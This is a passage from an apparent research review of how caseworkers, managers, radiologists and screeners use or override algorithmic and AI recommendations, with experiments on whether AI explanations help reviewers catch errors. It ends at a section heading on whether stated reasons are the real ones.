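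Another possible reason is that the caseworkers had goals other than the outcome the software predicted, which was months of stable employment within a year. In a survey of Swiss caseworkers, only about 25% named rapid re-employment as their main goal for low-skilled job seekers. About 40% named improving the client's personal situation, and 35% named lasting employment. A caseworker may believe the prediction and still send a client to a course to help them cope.

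So it is unclear whether this was algorithm aversion. Earlier Swiss research had found that caseworkers chose programmes no better than chance, which suggests that the software could have improved their choices. But because they didn't follow its advice, the trial could not show whether doing so would have got more people into work.

### Why offices differ

Polish clerks accepted the computer's profile unless they changed it, while Swiss caseworkers had to open a website to see a prediction. Heavy workloads would discourage staff from taking either extra step. Earlier experiments reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance, but this probably depends on the tool being the quickest way to finish the task, which it was not for busy Swiss caseworkers.

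Having to justify decisions can also make people rely on automation either less or more. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people rely on it less when they are accountable to others, but Polish clerks relied on it more because they feared their supervisors. The difference may depend on which decisions people have to justify. Someone who must defend every decision has a reason to check the file even when the computer is right, while someone who must defend only overrides can avoid having to justify anything by accepting the computer's result.

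Hurdles don't always stop overrides. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval, but they had the caller's account and the family's records to support their case. A clerk who has only a set of answers from a list has less evidence to show a supervisor.

Trust seems to matter less than one might expect. Many Polish job centres had a low opinion of profiling but used its results anyway, and Swiss caseworkers could ignore predictions without having to decide whether they were good. But the two countries differed in many other ways, and the Polish figures have no comparison group, so this explanation is tentative.

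Polish job centres all used the same scoring, but in many the computer effectively made the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. AlgorithmWatch attributes this difference to local organisational culture. *How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study of the same system, found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all affected how caseworkers supervised it.

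Behncke and colleagues suggest paying caseworkers to follow the software during a pilot, so that an agency can find out whether the software's predictions help. This would solve the problem in the Swiss trial. But one advantage of leaving the decision to caseworkers is that they can use what they know about a client's motivation or personality, and the payments would discourage them from doing so.

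## Does a reviewer improve on the algorithm, and when do reviewers stop checking?

The Swiss trial did not show whether caseworkers would have done better by following the software. To find out, researchers need to measure how well the person alone, the tool alone, and the two together perform on the same cases. Peng and colleagues measured all three in their experiment with biographies. The word-count model made the workers more accurate, but they did worse with its help than the model did alone.

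An employer who reports only that staff do better with a tool than without it has therefore not shown that the staff add anything.

### Managers who overrode a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The companies introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire anyone they liked. After a location introduced the test, its new hires stayed about 25% longer. This mattered because half of the companies' workers left within 99 days, after weeks of paid training.

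To compare managers, the researchers counted how often each one hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one in the same pool went without a job:

exception rate = pairs in which the manager chose the lower-rated applicant / the most such pairs the manager could have produced.

Suppose five greens, three yellows and two reds apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. The manager passed over four greens to hire the yellow, which counts as four exceptions. The maximum is 16, which would come from hiring both reds over the eight greens and yellows, so the exception rate is 4/16, or 0.25. The average in the data was 0.22.

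Managers override a test for different reasons. Hoffman and colleagues assume that a manager values an applicant at

(1 − *k*) × value to the company + *k* × anything else that appeals to the manager,

where *k* is larger for a more biased or mistaken manager. A manager with *k* = 0 makes exceptions only because of useful private information, so the exceptions should improve the hires. In the data, an exception rate one standard deviation higher (roughly 10 percentage points) went with 6% to 7% shorter stays. Whatever the managers with many exceptions knew about the applicants, it did not make up for their mistakes.

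Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom managers passed over at first and hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed in the job 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, which is within the margin of error.

Nobody randomised the overrides, and the records show who was hired but not who received an offer. A manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would look like a manager who ignored the test. The researchers partly addressed this by looking only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, and the result held. Among the quarter of hires with output records, they also found no sign that the exceptions made up for their short stays by working faster.

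This is good evidence that frequent overrides did harm in these jobs. It is weaker evidence for banning overrides, because every manager in the data had discretion and the study compares those who used it more with those who used it less. The managers also generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

### Radiologists who gave an accurate tool too little weight

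The most detailed evidence on how experts combine a tool's judgement with their own comes from medicine. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. They read some with an AI's predictions and some without, and some with the patient's clinical history and some without. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced specialists.

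The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, although it used only the X-ray. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's own reading with the AI's prediction would have been more accurate than 86% of them. But the radiologists who saw the AI's predictions did no better on average than those who didn't, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to those predictions. Seeing the patient's clinical history, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

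So the radiologists had useful information that the tool lacked, as the safeguard view assumes, but they lost its benefit when they combined it with the prediction. This fits Dawes's claim that people are better at finding the relevant facts than at combining them.

To see what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted the equation

log odds with the AI = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log odds without the AI.

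The odds are the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that the patient doesn't. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how much more likely its prediction is if the patient has the condition than if not. Someone who combined everything correctly would count only what the AI added to their own reading, and would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The estimates were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88.

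The low *b* means the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 50% likely, and the AI supplies new evidence that is ten times as likely if the patient has the condition as if the patient doesn't. The correct estimate is 91%, but with a *b* of 0.26 the radiologist moves only to about 65%.

The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%. The AI gives 30% because of the same shadow. This prediction adds little or nothing to what the radiologist knew, and may even be a reason to go slightly lower. But 30% is well above the 10% average, so a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence raises the probability, to about 50% with the estimated weights.

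This double counting explains why the AI's help cancelled out. In about a quarter of readings, double counting would still move the radiologist's assessment in the right direction without overshooting, and the AI reduced the average error by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In just over half, the assessment would move in the right direction but could overshoot, and the error rose by 0.032. In the remaining 22.5%, it would move in the wrong direction, and the error rose by 0.042. The AI improved readings when it was confident that a condition was absent and made them worse when it was unsure.

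These results are evidence against a universal tendency to defer to machines. The researchers had told the radiologists how well the AI performed and shown them 50 examples of its output, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought it inaccurate. Yet the radiologists gave its evidence less than a third of the weight they gave their own. If experts generally deferred to machines, a tool this accurate would have made most of them more accurate.

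However, an expert can give a tool too little weight on average and still make mistakes by following it, as these radiologists did when they counted the same shadow twice. The radiologists also differed widely, and 48% of them did improve with the AI. The estimate of 0.26 for *b* isn't comparable with the Greek teachers' weights of about 0.5, because those weights measure how far a teacher moved towards a number, while *b* measures how much of the evidence behind a prediction a radiologist used.

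A marker could double count in the same way if a machine's high score reflects fluent prose that the marker has already credited.

### When AI led the interview and recruiters decided

In the largest hiring experiment so far, recruiters assessed information that an AI had collected, without any recommendation from it. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that fills customer service jobs in the Philippines. The company received about 70,000 applications. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, the main comparison covers the 53,660 applications that the researchers randomly assigned to a human interviewer or an AI voice agent. The other eligible applicants could choose between the two.

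The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Applicants then took a standardised test, and a human recruiter used the interview and the test score to decide whether to make an offer. With AI-led interviews, 9.73% of applicants received an offer, compared with 8.70% with human-led ones, an increase of 12%. The share who started the job was 18% higher with AI-led interviews, and the share still employed after a month was 17% higher.

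Most of the 18% increase in starts came from the 12% increase in offers. Applicants accepted offers at similar rates in both groups, and those who accepted were 6% more likely to start if the AI had interviewed them. So the recruiters made more offers without choosing people who were less likely to start or stay. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel also report that the new workers were no less productive.

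Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* says that the results "favored AI". This is true of the interviewing, but people made the hiring decisions in both groups. The experiment shows that switching from human-led to AI-led interviews produced the gain, perhaps partly by changing how recruiters judged the interviews. It doesn't show how much the recruiters' judgement contributed, because there was no group in which a formula made the offers from the same interviews and test scores. Such a formula might have done better or worse than the recruiters.

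Recruiters who led an interview also assessed it, while those who assessed an AI-led interview had not taken part in it. Recruiters gave the AI-led interviews higher scores, but relied less on those scores and more on the language test when deciding on offers. Some of the gain could therefore have come from having someone other than the interviewer assess the interview, which a company could do without AI. A group in which one recruiter assessed another's interviews would have tested this.

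The AI-led interviews covered more topics and drew out more of the kind of conversation that predicted offers in human-led interviews. This supports the idea that the AI gave recruiters better material to judge, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from that. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the company.

### Why checking can fall as tools improve

A reviewer may know how to find a tool's errors and still not look for them. Checking takes time, and the more accurate the tool, the less often it turns anything up. A reviewer who weighs the effort against the benefit checks a recommendation only if

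(1 − accuracy) × detection rate × personal loss > cost of checking.

The detection rate is the share of errors that checking reveals, and the personal loss is what the reviewer loses when an error goes uncaught. In an invented example, the effort of checking is 1, the detection rate is 0.8 and the personal loss is 20.

| Accuracy of the tool | Expected benefit of checking | Does the reviewer check? | Errors that get through |
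|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 | Yes | 2% |
| 95% | 0.8 | No | 5% |
| 98% | 0.32 | No | 2% |

The tool makes half as many errors in the second row as in the first, but more than twice as many reach applicants, because the reviewer stops checking once the tool's accuracy passes 93.75%. Without checking, the tool must be 98% accurate to match the results with checking at 90%.

The reviewer's personal loss is probably small in much of hiring, because mistaken rejections rarely come to light. If only one in ten did, the expected loss in the example would be 2 instead of 20, and checking would not be worth the reviewer's time even if the tool were wrong half the time.

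The illustration assumes that a check never turns a correct decision into a wrong one. If checks sometimes do, less checking could improve decisions, as the evidence on hiring managers suggests.

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, develops a related model in which the tool's confidence varies from candidate to candidate. A candidate is either good or not. The tool produces a signal *s* between 0 and 1, and high signals are more common for good candidates. The tool's precision is *a*. At *a* = 1 the signal is useless, and as *a* grows it approaches certainty. If a share *p* of candidates are good, the probability that a candidate with signal *s* is good is

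*p* × *s*^(*a*−1) / (*p* × *s*^(*a*−1) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*)^(*a*−1)).

A recruiter can find out the truth about a candidate at a cost *C*, measured as a fraction of the value of a correct decision. Checking is worthwhile only when the tool's probability lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. Otherwise the recruiter follows the tool. A more precise tool produces more probabilities near 0 or 1, so the recruiter checks fewer candidates.

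The table works this out for *p* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.1.

| Precision *a* | Errors by the tool alone | Candidates the recruiter checks | Errors by the recruiter with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 20% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 10% | 0.7% |

Errors first rise and then fall as the tool improves. But the recruiter is better off with the tool in the third row than with the one in the second, because the saved effort matters more to the recruiter than the extra mistakes do. Most of the harm from those mistakes falls on the applicants, who have no say in how much the recruiter checks.

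The useless tool leads to perfect decisions in the model only because Dell'Acqua assumes that effort always reveals the truth. The same assumption produces his result that distrust of algorithms improves decisions, because distrust makes the recruiter check more often and checking never does harm. He acknowledges that in a more realistic model, effort would improve accuracy without making it perfect.

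### What happened when recruiters got a better tool

Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates to evaluate 44 résumés each. He built the résumés from an international survey of adult skills that had measured people's mathematical ability. The recruiters had to pick candidates based only on whether they were above a certain level in mathematics, so he could mark each decision right or wrong. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

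He randomly assigned each recruiter to work with no tool, a "bad" tool that was right about 75% of the time, a "good" one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was practically always right. He told them how accurate their tool was and let them practise with feedback. The results cover the last 32 résumés and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Tool | Tool alone | Recruiters with the tool | Seconds per résumé |
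|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| Bad | 75% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| Good | 85% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Practically perfect | over 99% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the good tool were less accurate than those with the bad one. When decisions are scored only as right or wrong, the difference is 1 percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counts the recruiters' confidence, the difference is about 0.2 points, which is clearer but still borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). The evidence that the better tool made decisions worse is therefore weak, though there is stronger evidence that it failed to make them much better.

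The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the bad tool spent about ten seconds longer on each résumé than those with no tool. Recruiters with the good tool spent about as long as those with none, so the difference is better described as the bad tool making people work harder than as the good tool making them stop reading. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of a résumé, did not differ significantly between the two tools.

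Mindless copying also can't explain the result for the good tool. Recruiters who copied it every time would have been right about 85% of the time, but the recruiters in the study were right only 74.4% of the time. Even with a tool they knew to be almost perfect, they were wrong on 15% of the résumés. Compared with the tool alone, they did worse because they overrode it too often, as the hiring managers did. The model doesn't account for this because it assumes that recruiters who make an effort are always right, and these recruiters were right only 72.3% of the time without help.

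Dell'Acqua attributes most of the bad tool's benefit to experienced recruiters, who he thinks were more willing to use their own judgement. The bad tool raised their accuracy by 3.1 percentage points and the good one by 1.0. Among less experienced recruiters, the gains were 0.4 points with the bad tool and 2.5 with the good one. These estimates have margins of error of several points. The experienced recruiters started out more accurate, so they gained less from the good tool but were still slightly more accurate with it than the less experienced ones.

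The experiment therefore gives an employer little reason to buy a worse tool, since the good tool alone did better than recruiters using either imperfect tool. But the comparison favours the tool, because the task was to judge one measurable skill from a short file. A recruiter who has spoken to the candidate, or who is looking for something the tool doesn't measure, has more to contribute.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), online participants decided whether statements were true or false while seeing an AI's estimate. They put in less effort when the AI was confident, but their own judgement became only slightly less precise. When people had to make every decision, showing them the AI's full estimate still led to better results than showing them no estimate.

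The participants' larger mistake was again to follow the AI too little. When it was confident, they would have been right more often by accepting its answer. The researchers attribute this to the participants' overconfidence in their own information, whereas the radiologists seemed to undervalue the AI's information. In both cases, lack of effort was not the main reason people failed to benefit from the AI.

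### Paying for vigilance, and the cost of disagreeing

If reviewers check less because checking isn't worth the effort, an employer can pay them more to do it. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon show that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as a tool's errors become rarer. An employer may then reasonably skip review, delay adopting the tool or even prefer a less reliable one.

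The earlier illustration shows why. The personal loss, or the bonus for catching an error, has to exceed

cost of checking / (error rate × detection rate).

With a checking cost of 1 and a detection rate of 0.8, this is 12.5 for a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, 25 for one that is wrong 5% of the time and 125 for one that is wrong 1% of the time. Bastani and Cachon's work also suggests that reviewers need less pay to stay alert when a tool is reliably good at some kinds of case and reliably poor at others, because they can concentrate on the poor ones.

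Reviewers can improve on an algorithm only if they can tell which of its recommendations are bad. In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), Sele and Chugunova let some participants adjust the predictions they received. These participants were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County were more likely to intervene when a score was inaccurate, but they had other information to check the scores against. Higher pay would not help reviewers who cannot tell a bad recommendation from a good one.

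A reviewer may also find an error and leave it. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), McLaughlin and Spiess model recommendations that can change what a decision-maker wants as well as what they believe. Once recorded, the recommendation becomes the default, and a decision-maker who departs from it may face an audit, for example, or blame if the override turns out badly. The decision-maker therefore follows the recommendation more than the evidence warrants.

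A simple example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that a wrong decision costs a manager 1 whichever way it goes, and that overriding the tool costs another 0.4 in paperwork and worry. If the manager thinks the recommendation is wrong with probability *q*, an override pays only when

*q* > (1 − *q*) + 0.4,

which means when *q* is above 0.7. A manager who is 60% sure that the tool has wrongly rejected someone will still confirm the rejection. More training in spotting errors would not change that decision. The Polish clerks who feared trouble with their supervisors may have been in this position.

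## Do explanations help reviewers catch errors, or persuade them?

An explanation can make checking more or less worth a reviewer's effort. It may make an error easier to find, for example by pointing a recruiter to the relevant dates on a CV. Or it may offer a coherent story that the reviewer accepts instead of looking for errors. A recruiter who has read a sensible paragraph about a candidate's limited experience may feel that the checking is already done.

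The earlier example, with a checking cost of 1, a detection rate of 0.8 and a personal loss of 20, can show both effects. When the tool is 95% accurate, the reviewer doesn't check. An explanation that halves the checking cost makes checking worthwhile, and uncaught errors fall from 5% to 1% of decisions. When the tool is 90% accurate, the reviewer does check. But if fluent explanations lead the reviewer to believe the tool is 95% accurate, the reviewer stops checking and uncaught errors rise from 2% to 10%.

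The two mechanisms differ in what they predict for wrong advice.

| | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation makes checking cheaper** | Reviewers follow it as often as before, or more | Reviewers follow it less |
| **Explanation replaces checking** | Reviewers follow it more | Reviewers follow it more |

Overall accuracy can't separate them. For yes-or-no decisions,

change in accuracy = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *m*

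where *p* is the tool's accuracy, *r* is the increase in how often reviewers follow correct advice, and *m* is the same increase for wrong advice. Suppose the tool is right 80% of the time and an explanation raises both rates by 10 percentage points. Accuracy then goes up by 6 points, even though reviewers now catch fewer errors.

### Written reasons at MIT Solve

The experiment closest to shortlisting comes from MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social ventures. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) had 228 people screen 48 proposals for a global health challenge. Some screeners saw pass-or-reject advice from the language model GPT-4, some saw the same advice with written reasons, and some saw no advice.

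A proposal had to meet five criteria. Three were factual: whether it had at least a prototype, addressed the challenge and used technology. The other two, which MIT Solve's staff considered subjective, were whether the application was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. For each criterion, GPT-4 gave a verdict and a rationale of around 200 words. Screeners had two and a half minutes per proposal, too little time to read the five rationales, even without the proposal.

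Each screener worked under two of the three conditions, in random order. Even when working without advice, screeners could open an AI-written summary of the proposal, so the control condition was not entirely free of AI.

The table shows how often screeners' decisions agreed with GPT-4's. The column for no advice is the agreement that would have occurred anyway.

| GPT-4's verdict | No advice | Advice only | Advice with reasons |
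|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Reject on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The reasons made a clear difference only in the bottom row, where they raised agreement by 12 percentage points (p = 0.006). Screeners can look up whether a project has a prototype, but not whether a proposal is good enough. Experts and non-experts responded about equally to advice to reject.

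This looks like persuasion, but the agreement figures alone don't prove it. On a subjective question, a good argument is relevant evidence, so a screener may be right to change their mind because of one.

The recommendation also had far more influence than the reasons. Across all proposals, evaluators agreed with the recommendation 54% of the time when they hadn't seen it, 73% when they saw it without reasons and 75% when they saw it with reasons. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account of the study by the consultancy Okoone, reports that evaluators accepted the recommendations 67% of the time overall, but that average includes people who never saw a recommendation.

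### Three versions of one experiment

The team has published several versions of its results, and the main figures look quite different. In the 2024 version, the rejection rate was 9 percentage points higher among screeners with AI advice than among those without it. The difference was 6.5 points when the AI gave only advice and 11.5 points when it also gave reasons. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendations.

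These are two ways of counting the same behaviour. GPT-4 advised rejecting 28 of the 48 proposals. Averaged over the two kinds of advice, seeing its verdict raised agreement by about 24.5 points for those proposals and by about 10 for the 20 it wanted to pass. So

change in agreement = (28/48) × 24.5 + (20/48) × 10 = 18.5 points

change in rejections = (28/48) × 24.5 − (20/48) × 10 = 10.1 points.

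Both are close to the published figures, so the "19%" is almost certainly 19 percentage points. A rise from 54% to about 74% is a relative increase of more than a third.

The versions are harder to reconcile on whether decisions improved. In 2024, Lane and colleagues reported in a supplementary analysis that screeners who saw the AI's advice without written reasons picked better proposals, as rated by external judges, than screeners who also saw reasons or those who worked alone. In the 2025 version, both groups with AI advice did better than people alone, and the written reasons brought no further improvement.

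A newer version circulated in August and September 2026. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes it as finding that recommendations without reasons improved decision quality, "whereas narrative explanations do not". The study does not seem to have appeared in a journal yet. Lane lists it on her website as the winner of a 2025 white-paper competition.

The versions differ on whether people given advice with explanations did better than people given no advice. In each version, advice without reasons helped, and adding reasons never improved on it. This is enough to doubt that the explanations helped screeners catch errors. It is weaker evidence that they did harm, although APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, a summary of press coverage, says the explanations degraded human judgment.

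According to Wright, the main problem in the newest version was false negatives, meaning proposals that screeners rejected but an expert panel would have advanced. Explanations made screeners especially likely to follow advice to reject, including when it was wrong. Wright also reports fewer productive overrides, as one would expect if explanations replace checking. However, Okoone adds that false positives fell. Almost anything that makes screeners stricter will produce more false negatives and fewer false positives, so some of the change was a general shift towards strictness.

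Of the 228 evaluators, 156 were students and recent graduates and 72 were MIT Solve staff, judges and affiliates, though Wright describes them all as experienced. This probably matters less than it sounds, because the two groups responded similarly.

### Why quality is hard to measure here

Nobody knows which of the 48 proposals would have succeeded. A rejected proposal doesn't get MIT Solve's money or support, so its later fate would be weak evidence of whether the rejection was a mistake. The researchers had to use other people's opinions as the standard, and in the newest version these come from a panel of four experts. On the subjective criteria, this amounts to comparing one set of opinions with another.

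The error rates depend heavily on how strict GPT-4's threshold and the expert panel were. Screeners without advice passed 68% of the proposals, whereas MIT Solve usually eliminates about half at this stage. The researchers set GPT-4's threshold to reject more than half and describe the cut-off as somewhat arbitrary. With a more lenient threshold, GPT-4 would have wrongly rejected fewer proposals, and so would screeners who followed it. If the expert panel had been stricter, more of the same rejections would have counted as correct.

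The 3,002 decisions also provide limited evidence about wrong advice, because only 28 proposals came with advice to reject and the experts would have disagreed with only some of those. A few unusually convincing rationales could therefore account for much of the result. The 2025 version includes a warning that explanations may increase the rejection of promising but unconventional proposals. That would be a serious problem in an innovation contest, but with so few proposals, the evidence is more a reason for another study than proof of the effect.

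### What the mouse clicks add

Lane and colleagues recorded mouse clicks for everyone except the MIT Solve staff. When GPT-4 advised rejecting a proposal on a factual criterion and gave its reasons, more clicks were associated with more overrides. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of clicks (about 2.7 times as many clicks) was associated with 33% higher odds of passing the proposal. When GPT-4 gave no reasons, the association was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

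The 33% needs some care, because it is relative to the pattern among screeners who had no advice. Over all proposals and conditions, more clicks went with *lower* odds of passing, by 18%. If the screeners without advice showed a similar pattern on these proposals, the combined effect of more clicking in the group with reasons would be

1.33 × 0.82 = 1.09,

or only about 9% higher odds.

The direction of cause is also unclear, because the study did not randomly assign screeners to click more. A screener who studies the proposal may discover that GPT-4 was wrong. But as Lane and colleagues mention, a screener who already disagrees with GPT-4 may click around for material to justify passing the proposal.

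The result was reversed for subjective rejections. Among screeners who saw only the verdict, more clicking was associated with more agreement, and the odds of a proposal passing fell by 19% for each one-unit increase in clicking. Lane and colleagues suggest that these screeners were trying to work out why GPT-4 had rejected the proposal, and that screeners given written reasons didn't need to. If so, even the screeners who searched were partly looking for GPT-4's reasons rather than forming their own view.

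Wright summarizes the mechanism as "people stop checking". The newest version reportedly includes analyses showing that the explanations replaced independent verification, but the click data from 2024 offer little support for this. The number of clicks differed only marginally between the three conditions (p = 0.09), and decision times did not differ, though the countdown left little room for a difference. People could still have used those clicks and minutes to read the rationale instead of the proposal.

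*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), an eye-tracking study, found that participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. But they did not accept significantly more of the advice or feel more confident in their decisions. An explanation can therefore draw attention away from the evidence without making people noticeably more likely to accept the advice.

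### Highlighted words that prompt overrides

Explanations don't always increase agreement with a model. Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl studied a model that read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. The explanation highlighted the words behind the prediction. Some were relevant to the job, such as "research" or "schools", and others revealed the person's gender, such as "he" or "she". Participants read the biographies and decided whether to override the model.

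According to Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the model when the highlighted words were about gender, but their overrides were no more accurate.

People followed the model less whether it was right or wrong, which neither of the two mechanisms predicts. In the earlier formula, *r* and *m* are therefore both negative. If people followed the model 4.5 percentage points less often in both cases, their accuracy would fall by 2.7 points with a tool that is right 80% of the time, but would rise with a tool that is usually wrong.

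The participants' reaction is understandable. A highlighted "she" is good evidence that the model uses gender, but weak evidence that it has misclassified this person. A model can use the pronoun and still correctly classify a woman who teaches in a primary school. A wrong prediction explained by job-related words is more worrying for an employer, because the words can look reassuring.

A reviewer may also have a good reason to override an AI that is unrelated to accuracy. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and received an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. These overrides cost money, but a lender who objects to the discrimination may think they were worth it, so whether they were productive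 depends on whether discrimination counts as an error.

Chan's participants could also choose whether to see the explanations. When their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. They avoided them less when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics, so he interprets the avoidance as wilful ignorance. A recruiter who is paid for filling vacancies may have a similar reason not to read the explanation.

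In a second experiment by Chan, participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate. People can therefore leave a useful explanation unread, which is another reason a study may find that explanations have no effect.

### When checking is cheap

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) cites five studies from 2020 and 2021 as evidence that explanations had done little to reduce over-reliance on AI. When the AI was wrong, people still made worse decisions on average than they would have made without it. The paper explains this using dual-process theory, which holds that people mostly think quickly and use shortcuts, and it tests interfaces that force them to slow down.

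Helena Vasconcelos and her colleagues at Stanford and the University of Washington asked whether explanations would matter if they took less mental effort to scrutinise, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* Someone who has to work through a difficult explanation to check an answer may as well solve the problem alone, and accepting the answer is easier than doing either.

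Participants in the experiments had to find the right exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. They helped less when they were hard to follow. People also relied on the AI less when they were paid more for accuracy. These results fit the idea that people decide, perhaps without much thought, whether checking is worth the effort. They are hard to reconcile with a fixed tendency to defer to machines.

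A maze is close to an ideal case, though, because it has one correct exit and anyone can see whether a proposed route runs through a wall. The MIT Solve results only partly fit the same account. On subjective criteria, reviewers had no easy way to check the advice, and the reasons increased agreement. On factual criteria, where easy checks should have helped most, the reasons made no significant difference to agreement. But the agreement figure combines correct and wrong rejections, so reviewers could have caught more errors while also trusting correct advice more, with the two effects offsetting each other.

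Some of the reasons given in hiring and grading are much easier for a reviewer to check than others. A claim that a candidate left a job in 2022 takes seconds to check. A claim that the candidate has no management experience takes longer, because the reviewer has to search the whole file for a counterexample, and the experience may appear under another name. Other reasons, including some of the most consequential, give the reviewer nothing definite to check. One example is the Talenteria summary that described a candidate as lacking "depth".

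In grading, a quick check of the stated reason won't reveal that the penalty for a real mistake is too severe, which is the kind of error Mahinpei and colleagues found. The check can show whether the reason is accurate, but not whether it produced the score.

### What later studies have found

Later research has not produced a simple answer. Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues ran controlled studies with reasoning problems and initially called the result a "Persuasion Paradox", in which fluent explanations raised people's confidence and their reliance on the AI. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), people recovered from the AI's errors 16.2% of the time when they saw an explanation, and 37.5% of the time when they saw the model's estimated probability of being right.

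Cohen and colleagues revised the paper in August 2026 and dropped the word "persuasion". The two percentages are still there, but the difference in error recovery across all four kinds of support was not statistically significant (p = 0.055). That is too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 to count as evidence that explanations make no difference, but it does mean the two percentages are not a settled effect. They now conclude that no single kind of support works for every task.

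Expertise may matter where a case has a correct answer. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes a study of skin disease published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. People without medical training deferred to an AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. Physicians in the same study were not significantly more accurate when given explanations, but their confidence matched their accuracy better, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

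That benefit is modest but possibly useful, since a reviewer who knows which decisions are doubtful can pass them to a colleague. At MIT Solve, by contrast, experts were not visibly less susceptible to advice to reject than less experienced reviewers. A physician can compare an image with many confirmed diagnoses, while an experienced judge of social ventures has few confirmed answers to learn from. Hiring managers are probably more like the judges, since they rarely find out how the people they rejected would have done.

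### The missing evidence on explained grades

The most direct test for grading is a separate trial of AI-suggested marks with explanations, which Goulas and colleagues registered in September 2025. They planned to have about 1,500 schoolteachers each mark several short pieces of invented student work. The teachers would see no suggested mark, an AI's mark, or the same mark with some context from the rubric and a one-sentence rationale. Some of the suggested marks would be deliberately wrong, so the researchers could measure separately how often teachers accept correct marks and how often they reject wrong ones.

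This design would correct two weaknesses of the earlier Greek experiment, in which every teacher saw a suggested mark and every suggested mark was wrong. It would not show which part of the explanation had an effect, because the rubric context and the rationale always appear together. A single sentence also gives a language model much less room to persuade than the 200-word rationales at MIT Solve, so a reassuring result might not apply to tools that write longer explanations.

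The planned sample could detect an effect of the size found at MIT Solve, but not a small one. Suppose each teacher sees one wrong suggested mark, and half of those shown no explanation accept it. With 500 teachers in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 9 percentage points. It would be somewhat more sensitive if each teacher marked several pieces with wrong suggestions.

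The trial was due to end in January 2026, but its registry entry, last updated in October 2025, contains no results. Xiao and colleagues' essay graders marked more accurately with a tool that explained its scores. But they received the score, the confidence estimate and the explanation together, so the explanation may not have contributed to the improvement.

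## Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Checking a stated reason against the file can't show whether that reason affected the score. An explanation can be unfaithful by leaving out a factor that mattered or by citing one that made no difference. Researchers can test for both by changing the file and running the tool again.

### A matched pair of résumés

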